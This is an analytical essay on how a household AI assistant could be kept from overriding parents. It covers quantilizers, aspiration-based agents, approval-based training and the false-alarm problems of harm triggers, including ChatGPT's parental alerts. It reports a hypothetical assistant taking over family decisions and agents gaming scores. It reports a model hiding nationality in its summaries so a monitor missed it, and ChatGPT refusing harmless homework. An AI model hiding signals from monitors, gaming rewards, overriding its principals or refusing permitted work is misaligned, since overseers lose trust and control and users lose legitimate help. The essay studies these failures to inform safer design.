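With *q* = 1, the agent copies the helpers. As *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to maximizing over the actions the helpers might take. The table uses invented figures for what careful helpers would do on an ordinary day.

| Action | Expected *W* | Helpers | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | Maximizer |
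|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impose music lessons | 73.9 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% | 100% |
| Take over | 69.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Suggest an earlier bedtime | 69.3 | 4.9% | 49% | 90% | 0% |
| Leave the family alone | 69.0 | 95% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Step 4 can make an action more likely than it was under γ by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If P_q(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a*, then P_q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying both sides by any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, and adding up over all actions, gives

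E_q[*c*] = Σ P_q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*) = E_γ[*c*]/*q*.

The expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the helpers. This holds for every such cost at once, including costs the designers never thought of. The designers need only choose helpers who seldom violate the parents' authority, without putting a number on that authority as they would with a penalty.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple, while someone who picks the apple that scores highest on a flawed test might get the rotten one. Quantilizers also offer some defense against Armstrong's problem. Careful helpers hardly ever build a maximizing program and put it in charge of a child, so a quantilizer hardly ever does either.

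### A thousand decisions

Let the cost be 1 for a takeover and 0 for anything else. If careful helpers take over a family decision once in 10,000 cases and *q* is 0.01, the assistant does so at most once in 100. That may be tolerable for a single decision. But an assistant that faces thirty decisions a day reaches 1,000 in about a month, and the bound then permits up to ten expected takeovers, compared with 0.1 for the helpers.

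Designers can tighten the bound by raising *q*, but this weakens the search. With *q* = 0.1, the bound permits one takeover a month. Even at *q* = 1, when the assistant copies the helpers, it would take over about once a year. An assistant stays below the bound whenever takeovers rank too low to reach the top fraction. In the table they rank second, so the assistant takes over exactly as often as the bound permits.

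Quantilizing each decision separately gives weaker protection against plans that need several steps. Suppose a lasting takeover requires the passwords, then the calendar, then the bank card. If helpers take each step independently once in 1,000 cases, they complete all three once in a billion. An assistant that quantilizes each decision with *q* = 0.01 can take each step up to one time in ten, and all three up to one time in 1,000, which is a million times the helpers' rate. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

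Designers could instead have the assistant quantilize a plan for the whole month. The three-step takeover would then be at most 100 times as likely as under the helpers, which limits its probability to one in ten million. The bound on single takeovers would stay at ten a month, 100 times the helpers' average of 0.1. The designers would also need to know how trusted helpers behave over entire months, which is much harder to learn than how they respond to one missed bedtime.

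*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Babysitters and grandparents are the obvious models for a household, but none of them has read every message in the house. Their behavior does include something like a harm threshold, since a careful babysitter overrules parents mostly in emergencies. A quantilizer with a model of what helpers do in each kind of situation would share that restraint, though it could be up to 1/*q* times as likely as they are to overrule parents when there is no emergency.

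### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the part the agent's score measures and a hidden part. If the hidden part can only subtract value, the bound on costs becomes a guarantee about overall results. When trusted behavior loses *k* on average through the hidden part, the quantilizer's true expected value is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes the teacher often makes too, which would limit *k*.

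Suppose a takeover harms the family by 50 points that *W* doesn't count. If the helpers take over once in 10,000 decisions, the average harm is 0.005 points per decision. With a quantilizer at *q* = 0.01, it is at most 0.5 points. So quantilizing is sure to beat copying the helpers only if choosing from the top 1% raises *W* by about half a point or more.

The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also add unlimited value. A babysitter's aimless chat with the child may do some good that *W* misses, and an assistant that selects for *W* might drop the chat but keep the harmful actions. Carey proves that in this unrestricted case, only copying the trusted behavior has any guarantee. He also shows that adding a bonus to the score for resembling the helpers does not replace quantilizing, because an agent that maximizes the combined score still tends to settle on one action, which could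 be the takeover.

His experiments gave mixed results. He trained agents on three simulated tasks where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. An ordinary learning agent exploited the score in all three. It parked a car on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line when rewarded for moving right, and it fell over when rewarded for leaning a walking robot forward. In pinball, it trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat this agent in every task, but only one of them, with *q* = 0.01 in the robot task, did substantially better than imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

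### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that aims for a set of acceptable outcomes instead of maximizing a quantity. The user names several measurements and specifies which expected totals are acceptable. One of the paper's examples is an order for ten apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than one euro each. The agent works out which totals it can still reach from each situation and chooses actions, at random if necessary, that keep the expected totals within the user's set. After each step, it sets a new range for what remains. If the user's set was reachable at the start, the method is guaranteed to meet it. Usually many plans do, so the designers can favor cautious ones.

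For a family, the set could require an expected *W* of at least 60, no more than 0.1 expected overrides a month, and no more than twenty opened messages. This limits monitoring and control directly, without weighing them against the child's welfare.

However, the limits apply to averages, which matters most when the target is narrow. The simplest version, in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, makes the expected value of one variable equal a set number. If that number is a *W* of 70, the assistant can reach it by imposing music lessons with a probability of about 20% and otherwise leaving the family alone, since 69 + 0.204 × 4.9 ≈ 70. A range with a low ceiling is worse, because if the acceptable *W* ends at 75 and the child is already at 80, the assistant has to make the child's life worse.

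Designers could also add a serious-harm condition to the set, such as a probability of at most 1% that *W* falls below 40. In the household with a 2% risk, only the takeover meets this condition, but it breaks the limit on overrides. No plan then meets every condition, and someone has to decide which one to relax. A permission gate settles this in advance. The method also assumes a complete model of a finite world in which the agent sees everything relevant, and no family meets those assumptions.

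### Short-horizon training with approval

Much of what an assistant might do to a family takes several steps, such as alarming the parents on Monday so that they agree to something on Friday. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its results, can teach such plans even if nobody intended them, because Friday's reward also strengthens Monday's behavior. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut that connection. An ordinary agent learns to maximize

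reward now + expected future rewards,

whereas theirs learns to maximize

reward now + approval now.

An overseer gives the approval by judging how useful the action will be later, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Under Everitt and colleagues' test for control incentives, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while the agent with approval has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

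Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. The approval method produced lower measured scores but better programs, as judged by tests the model had never seen. In the second, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model trained the ordinary way learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. The model trained with approval didn't do this. In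 the third, a simple simulated agent had to push one block into a hole. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to obstruct a camera with one of the blocks so that it could score twice.

These are small settings with models that are old by late 2026, but one further result is directly relevant to families. When the researchers based approval on how another model's loan decisions turned out, the hidden signals came back. Similarly, if parents approve Monday's alarming message only on Friday, after seeing how much the child enjoyed the lessons it saved, they restore the reward for frightening them.

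The method can't prevent manipulation that takes only one step. A flattering or misleading message that wins immediate approval is still rewarded, so the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. Approval also doesn't protect the parents' authority unless the overseer values that authority. An overseer who approves whatever looks best for the child will teach the assistant to override parents openly, through steps that each look sensible.

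### When to act and how hard to search

A serious-harm trigger restricts when the assistant may act against the parents, but not how hard it searches for the best action. Mild optimization restricts that search whether or not anything is wrong, but does not by itself stop the assistant from acting against the parents when the child faces no serious harm.

In the earlier example of the empty inhaler and slow-to-answer parents, ordering the refill does more for the child than sending a reminder, and taking over in addition to ordering it adds half a point. Suppose careful helpers would do nothing in 20% of such cases, send a reminder in 60%, order the refill in 19.99% and take over in 0.01%. The quantilizers in the table use *q* = 0.01.

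| Design | Ordinary day, 2% risk | Empty inhaler, 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, then full maximization | Suggests an earlier bedtime | Orders the refill and takes over |
| Quantilizer without a trigger | Suggests an earlier bedtime (90%), imposes music lessons (9%) or takes over (1%) | Orders the refill (99%) or also takes over (1%) |
| Trigger, then quantilizer | Suggests an earlier bedtime | Orders the refill (99%) or also takes over (1%) |

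A trigger followed by full maximization still leaves the response to an emergency unlimited. A quantilizer without a trigger handles the emergency much better, but it also interferes when there is no emergency. If all thirty daily decisions resembled the ordinary one in the table, it would override the parents about three times a day even though the child was safe. Target ranges and approval training have the same problem unless someone writes a limit on overrides into the range or the overseer's instructions.

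Combining the two methods solves most of this, but the assistant still offers advice at every opportunity, because advice passes the gate and ranks highest among the permitted actions. Raising *q* to 0.1 would keep it quiet about half the time, which no trigger setting can do.

Mild optimization also makes the assistant less likely to inflate its risk estimate to open the gate. If careful helpers would report a risk of 11% instead of 2% once in 10,000 reports, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most once in 100. At thirty reports a day, that could still mean a false alarm every three or four days, so a separate estimator remains the better safeguard.

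### What a weaker search costs

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that conservative optimization would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and that the benefits are unlikely to justify the loss. It says short-horizon training also reduces performance, and calls for more experiments on whether such methods can become competitive. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of performance. Their method would probably never have found the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. They thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025 and meant their method for much more capable ones.

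In a household, some of the performance that a quantilizer gives up doesn't hurt the parents. On the ordinary day, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 reaches an average *W* of 69.7, against 73.9 for the maximizer. The gap comes from music lessons that the parents don't want, and that an assistant with a serious-harm trigger would forgo anyway. With the empty inhaler, the quantilizer scores only half a point lower than the maximizer.

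The drawback is serious when the right response is one that the trusted helpers rarely made. Suppose paramedics are at the door, the parents aren't answering, and the assistant can unlock the door remotely. If the base distribution comes from helpers who mostly had no such lock, unlocking the door may appear in only one comparable case out of 1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would then unlock it at most 10% of the time.

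A theoretical result from 2026 is more favorable to restraint. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue an imperfect description of what their designers want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fully capable agent does worse than a policy chosen with no information at all, unless the description contains an impractically large amount of information. They then consider an agent that maximizes

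λ × (expected score) − (distance from the uninformed policy),

where λ sets the pressure to optimize and the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. However little information the description contains, there is some description and some λ above zero with which this agent beats the uninformed policy, provided that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Under their conditions, a moderate amount of optimization is better than either none or the maximum.

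This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's judgment. A limited agent can beat an uninformed one and still fall far short of what people want from it, and Marklund and colleagues say that constraining an AI's capabilities limits its value. Their theorem establishes only that a suitable λ exists. It gives no method for finding one and doesn't guarantee that the designers' own description works. Designers of a household assistant would have to find the right *q* by trial, and if they judged the trials by *W* alone, they would keep lowering *q*. In the table for the ordinary day, average *W* rises from 69.0 for the helpers to 69.2 at *q* = 0.1, 69.7 at *q* = 0.01 and 73.9 for the maximizer.

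## How a serious-harm trigger misfires and widens in use

A serious-harm trigger works only if the assistant monitors every family, including the great majority in which no child is in danger. Even a trigger with no gaps in its design depends on a detector that can miss a child in danger or raise an alarm about one who is safe.

### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

Suppose an assistant serves one million children, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are at serious risk. If it detects 90% of those children and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000, it raises 9,000 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones. Only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

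In general, if *p* is the share of children at risk, *s* the share of those children that the detector catches, and *f* the share of safe children that it flags, the proportion of correct alarms is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Safe children outnumber endangered ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate (*f*) among them produces more false alarms than there are real cases. For half the alarms to be right, *f* would have to fall to about 0.9%.

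| Per million children | Correct alarms | False alarms | Children missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 9,000 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Same detector, but only 0.1% of children at risk | 900 | 49,950 | 100 | 2% |
| Stricter detector that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.5% | 6,000 | 4,950 | 4,000 | 55% |
| First detector, plus a reviewer who confirms 90% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones | 8,100 | 2,475 | 1,900 | 77% |

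An alarm that is right 15% of the time is enough to open a gate set at 10%. If a child is at serious risk when their *W* will fall below 40 unless somebody acts, the alarm raises the estimate for that child from 1% to 15%, and the gate opens for all 58,500 families. This happens even though the assistant has calculated correctly, because a 10% gate allows up to nine false alarms for each correct one.

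Whether that is tolerable depends on how the assistant responds to the alarm. Suppose responding to a correct alarm saves the child 50 points, and responding to a false one leaves the family *c* points worse off, this time counting the parents' loss of authority. Responding is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above *c*/(50 + *c*). That threshold is about 1% for a text message to the parents that does half a point of harm, and about 17% for a takeover that does 10 points, so an alarm with a 15% chance of being correct justifies the message but not the takeover.

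An assistant that is always present also has many chances to be wrong. If a detector checks each child once a week, wrongly flags 5% of safe children each time, and makes independent errors, 93% of safe children will set off at least one false alarm within a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because a detector that doesn't flag a family's dark jokes one week probably won't flag them the next. But if errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of safe children over a year would require a weekly error rate of about 0.1%.

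### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI already runs a trigger of this kind in ChatGPT. It tells parents about a danger instead of overriding them, so it mainly risks the teenager's privacy. But it has the same detection problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025) describes the original design. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and automated systems look for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team of trained people reviews what the systems find. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company expected some false alarms and preferred them to staying silent. When the response is only a message, weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of silence supports that preference.

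OpenAI soon widened the trigger. In July 2026, it began to alert parents when it deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) justifies the alerts by saying that parents should know when something serious has happened, and mentions advice from Moonshot, an organization that works to prevent online violence. An update to the original announcement, also included in the Swedish version, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), describes the alerts as narrow and excludes fiction, gaming, political discussion, general anger and abstract questions. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 and added alerts about eating disorders.

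The trigger went from one category to three in eleven months. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert is sent, but the process for deactivated accounts may differ. The alert includes the type of concern but not the conversation, which protects the teenager's privacy from the parents but not from the systems and reviewers that decide whether to send it.

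### Four alerts in 1,440 test prompts

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested the alerts before and after the August launch. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assessment by the nonprofit's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Every account in these tests belonged to an adult posing as a teenager.

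| Test | What the testers sent | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| One linked account, before the launch | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another linked account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
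| More than a dozen new linked accounts, after the launch | Explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, for between five minutes and an hour | None |

A parent doesn't need 251 alerts about one child, so the low ratio of alerts to prompts matters less than whether a first alert arrives and how soon. No alerts arrived on the new accounts.

The institute concluded that the alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has accumulated rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time may not trigger an alert. The institute says that when it tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

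*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the tests, saying that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. A representative told Tech Times UK that OpenAI uses this time to check that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and that it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The institute checked its new accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so the institute stood by its conclusion.

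OpenAI's objection weakens that conclusion but doesn't refute it. The accounts that had weeks of sensitive conversation had also been linked for weeks, so either fact could explain why only they produced alerts. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can distinguish the two explanations, and there were little more than a dozen of them. The linking delay also can't explain the alert that came three days late. In an earlier test, in November 2025, Common Sense Media had waited at least 24 hours for alerts, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

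ChatGPT sometimes failed to offer crisis resources when they were warranted and offered them when they weren't. After the launch, 26% of its replies to 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource didn't offer a hotline, a named professional or a general medical service. It offered such a resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. The share of replies urging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI pointed to its own larger data, which showed hotline information appearing more often for users under 18, but a rise in referrals can include many that nobody needs.

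A correct alarm can also go to the wrong person. One of the institute's invented teenagers, a suicidal 14-year-old named Amara, lives with an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. If Amara is linked to her father, the alert goes to the man she fears, and detecting her distress sooner would only alert him sooner. Diekema's net-benefit condition would require someone to consider this before sending the alert.

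On the day the assessment came out, OpenAI also published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). Nearly half paused or stopped within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the news. These figures suggest that most use is unremarkable, which is the situation in which false alarms outnumber correct ones, but they don't measure how many alerts are correct. If alerts do require a long history of sensitive conversation, someone who chats for 15 minutes a day will take a long time to build one up.

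### Alerts in seven risk areas

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had tested an earlier version of the alerts in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model write questions in a child's voice and revise each one up to 15 times to get an inappropriate answer. People then entered the questions in a child account and watched the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

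Alerts came intermittently for physical harm, which produced the most, and for pornography and some health questions. None came for privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware. OpenAI had introduced the trigger as a response to possible self-harm, so it was already going off outside its announced purpose, while missing some cases of physical harm. The researchers couldn't see inside the system, and some missing alerts may have been emails that failed to arrive. They also didn't check their questions against the way real children write.

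ChatGPT also refused harmless requests, such as homework on anatomy or advice on avoiding hackers, and parents never heard about those refusals. Ersoz and colleagues recommend alerts in more categories, or at least a choice of categories, and summaries that show parents which harmless questions ChatGPT blocked. Each suggestion makes sense on its own, but together they would turn a trigger for emergencies into a regular report on what a child asks. People can easily cite a missed case as a reason to widen the trigger, even when the trigger already covered that case and the system failed to detect it.

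### From harm to the likelihood of harm

OpenAI announced its new categories. A threshold can also widen while its wording stays the same, and child-protection law shows one way this happens.

In England and Wales, the Children Act 1989 lets a court put a child into care only if the child "is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm" because of inadequate parenting or because the child is beyond parental control. The test can hardly leave out likely harm, since a court that had to wait for the injury could not prevent it, but its reach then depends on how courts read "likely". In *Re H* (1996), the House of Lords decided that the word means a real possibility, one "that cannot sensibly be ignored" given how grave the feared harm is, even if the chance of that harm is below 50%.

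The same judgment limited how far the test could widen. A 15-year-old girl had said that her mother's partner had abused her for years. A jury acquitted him of rape, but the local authority still pursued care orders for her three younger sisters. The trial judge thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth but could not find that the abuse had probably happened. By three votes to two, the Lords held that this possibility was not enough to justify the orders. A court may act on a real possibility of future harm, but it must base that prediction on facts proved on the balance of probabilities.

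The duty to investigate starts earlier. A local authority must make enquiries when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child is suffering or is likely to suffer significant harm. This is sensible, because nobody can prove facts before looking for them. It also puts a suspicion on top of a likelihood. Suppose a 10% risk counts as likely harm, and a 20% chance that a child faces such a risk counts as reasonable suspicion. If the child otherwise faces no risk, the overall probability of harm is only 2%, the same as in the household where everything is going well. (Scotland's Named Person scheme went further and needed no sign of danger at all.)

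An assistant can stack probabilities in this way without detecting a legal boundary, because it handles all of them as numbers. If a child writes "I hate it here," the message is a fact. The assistant may infer from it that the child is depressed, then predict from that inference that the depression will lead to self-harm. A rule modeled on *Re H* would let the assistant act on a prediction only if someone had established the facts on which it was based.

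English judges have also resisted treating ordinary bad parenting as significant harm. In *Re L*, a care case reported in 2007, Mr Justice Hedley wrote that "society must be willing to tolerate very diverse standards of parenting", including barely adequate ones. But Parliament has widened the definition of harm, and the change is easy to defend, as most changes that widen a threshold are. Since 2005 the definition has included harm from seeing or hearing someone else's ill-treatment, which covers children who witness domestic violence.

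### From serious cases to milder ones

People's sense of what counts as serious depends on what else they have been seeing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed volunteers 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. The mix of colors stayed the same for one group, but for the other the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, and these volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

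Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't stop this shift, and neither did telling them to be consistent and offering them money for it. When blue dots became more common, the shift went the other way. The same pattern appeared in judgments closer to those of a child-protection worker. As threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800, people saw threats in faces that had seemed harmless before. As unethical proposals became rarer in a series of 240 research plans, people rejected plans they would previously have accepted.

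A person who reviews an assistant's alarms could shift in the same way. If the assistant succeeds and serious cases become rare, a missed meal or a gloomy poem may start to look serious. A numerical threshold in software doesn't drift by itself, but designers train and adjust the detector on reviewers' judgments, so its standard can shift with theirs. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with household assistants, and Levari's volunteers made quick judgments in a laboratory, not decisions about real families.

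Reducing the number of children at serious risk also makes the alarms less accurate, even if every standard stays fixed. If that number falls from 10,000 to 4,000, the original detector raises 3,600 correct alarms and 49,800 false ones, and the share that is correct drops from 15% to about 7%. Reviewers then spend even more of their time on children who are safe, the same condition under which the volunteers' standards shifted.

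### From exception to routine

The United States also has a threshold for investigating families, and investigations are common there. *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children* (Kim, Wildeman and colleagues, 2017) used national records from 2003 to 2014 and estimated that 37.4% of children are the subject of a child-protection investigation by age 18. The estimate was 53% for Black children, 28% for white children, and about 10% for Asian and Pacific Islander children.

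A constant yearly chance of investigation of about 2.6% adds up to 37% over 18 years. Wildeman, Emanuel and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The Prevalence of Confirmed Maltreatment Among US Children* that 12.5% of children have a confirmed case by age 18. The two studies cover different years, but together they imply that most investigated children never have a confirmed case. This doesn't mean that most investigations are mistakes, since some children suffer maltreatment that nobody can prove, and some investigations lead to useful help.

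The law encourages people to report when in doubt. US states generally require teachers and doctors to report suspected abuse, can punish them for failing to, and protect them if they make a mistaken report in good faith. A teacher who reports a family whose child is safe loses little, and most of the harm falls on the family. The company behind a household assistant would have a similar incentive to report. It might lose some subscribers over a thousand unnecessary alarms, but a child's death that its product failed to prevent could ruin it.

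An assistant also makes far more decisions than a teacher does. At thirty checks a day, it makes nearly 100,000 before a nine-year-old turns 18. If it wrongly overrides the parents an average of once per 100,000 checks, and its errors are independent, about 63% of families will experience a wrongful override by then. If designers train a detector on official records, it could also reproduce the racial gap in investigations, because it would learn to predict who gets investigated as well as who comes to harm.

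### Birchley's complaint that the threshold is too narrow

Some critics think the threshold covers too few cases. The bioethicist Giles Birchley argues against it in *Harm is all you need?* Wilkinson and Nair (2016), in *Harm isn't all you need*, summarize his three complaints: the idea of harm has negative connotations, its scope is too narrow, and it is indeterminate. Birchley would keep best interests as the standard and clarify the values that should inform it.

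The complaint about connotations matters because telling parents that they are harming their child is an accusation, while telling them that another option would be better leaves room for friendly disagreement. Birchley suspects that judges, too, hear a claim of harm as an accusation. If an assistant's alarms are right 15% of the time, it makes 49,500 such accusations against parents whose children are safe. The assistant could convey the same information without accusing parents by asking them to check on something.

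A trigger this narrow leaves measurable welfare losses unprevented. Suppose that, among one million children, 1% would each lose 50 points of welfare to serious harm, and another 10% would each lose 5 points to late bedtimes, neglected teeth or the wrong school. Each group would lose 500,000 points in total. If everyone in the second group stays above 40, a perfect serious-harm trigger prevents the first group's loss but not the second's.

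Wilkinson and Nair defend the threshold by separating what parents ought to do from what the law should make them do. "Not everything that ought to happen is a matter for the law", they write. They agree with Birchley that any choice bad enough to cross the harm threshold also falls short of the child's best interests, but they point out that a choice can fall short of those interests without crossing the threshold. The threshold is meant to separate such choices from those the law should override. One example they give is vitamin K for newborns. An injection appears to prevent bleeding better than an oral dose, although no randomized trial had addressed the question. A doctor can recommend the injection to parents who prefer the oral dose without asking a court to impose it.

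The same reply works for an assistant that can still give advice. It can mention the dentist to the parents of a child losing 5 points. Some parents will ignore the advice, so part of the 500,000 points will stay lost. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to explain why the assistant should be able to enforce its view on every family, including those where it is mistaken.

### Whose view of harm counts?

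Diekema conceded that people will disagree about what counts as serious. A more precise definition would not resolve some of these disagreements. If Jehovah's Witness parents are right that a blood transfusion endangers their child's salvation, then the transfusion is the serious and imminent harm, and refusing it is necessary to prevent that harm. These parents can accept all of Diekema's conditions and still reach the opposite conclusion from the doctors.

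A court that orders the transfusion is therefore not neutral between the two beliefs. It assumes that blood doesn't endanger salvation, or at least that the state should give this possibility no weight. Most people will think the court is right. But a strictly neutral state would have to let some children die, so a harm threshold that protects them depends on a view of the world that some parents reject.

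Even saving a life doesn't always end the disagreement. In 2009, a hospital in Pennsylvania treated a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness with severe anemia. She and her parents refused blood, her doctor sought a court order, and the transfusion saved her life. She came back four years later and told a group of medical students that she would rather have died pure. Religion isn't essential to such cases either. Billy Best was 16 when he gave up chemotherapy for Hodgkin's disease that had an 80% chance of curing him. Whether that was a serious harm depends partly on how one compares a shorter life without the treatment to a longer one with it. (He survived, but the outcome doesn't show that the risk was a good one.)

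The household assistant's designers make this choice when they set the scale for *W*, where parents don't see it. If they score death at 0 and life after a transfusion at 80, they have sided with the doctors before any family installs the product. A judge at least hears the parents and explains the decision to them. One company's scale would apply to every family it serves, so parents should be able to find out what the assistant treats as harm before they give it access to anything.

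### Imminence, review, fixed categories and audits

A trigger that covers likely harm as well as actual harm needs a condition of imminence. In *Doctrinal Incoherence and the Harm Principle in Parental Medical Decision-Making* (2026), the law professor Betsy Malloy proposes three levels for American law on parents' medical decisions. When harm is imminent and life-threatening, the state must intervene. When harm is substantial but not imminent, the state may intervene only if there is evidence that this particular child faces a serious risk. When a decision is merely less than ideal, the state must defer to the parents.

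The middle level requires individual evidence, which excludes much of what a detector produces. If a score means that 15% of similar children are in danger, that is a reason to find out more about this child, but it is not yet individual evidence. Malloy's levels also suit slow dangers better than a rule of waiting for an emergency. Another of the institute's invented teenagers has been making herself vomit for a year, now up to twice a day. No single evening stands out as the moment to act, but her own messages would be individual evidence. The top level, by contrast, would require an immediate response to a first explicit threat of suicide, however little sensitive conversation came before it.

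In the table of detectors, adding an outside reviewer raises the share of correct alarms from 15% to 77%, but it also raises the number of missed children from 1,000 to 1,900. Reviewing 58,500 alarms at ten minutes each takes 9,750 hours. If that many came in every week, the company would need about 240 full-time reviewers. Josh Golin, a children's advocate, told Engadget that he would like to know how many ChatGPT chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them, and how long they spend on each. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how careful the reviews are.

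A fixed list of categories, with exclusions like those OpenAI published for its alerts about violence, makes it harder for a trigger to widen unnoticed. But the list should be possible to change, because one frozen in September 2025 would never have covered a teenager who restricts her eating and faints after practice. Designers could require evidence that the trigger works in its existing categories before they add another. To catch the kind of drift that Levari and colleagues found, they could also keep a set of old cases and mix them in with new ones every few months. If reviewers call more of the old cases serious than they did before, their standard has widened.

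Finally, an audit has to measure both missed alerts and false alarms. The ChatGPT tests measured mainly missed alerts, because the testers' conversations were full of crises and couldn't show how often OpenAI alarms the parents of a teenager who is fine. The auditor should also be independent of the company. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it keeps editorial control.

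False alarms are easier to audit than missed children, because auditors can follow up a random sample of the alarms. Missed children are hidden among all those the detector didn't flag. In the example with one million children, only about one in 940 of the unflagged children is at serious risk, so finding ten of them by random sampling would mean examining the private lives of about 9,400 families that had never set off an alarm. Simulated accounts avoid that intrusion, but they test the trigger only on crises that someone thought to include.
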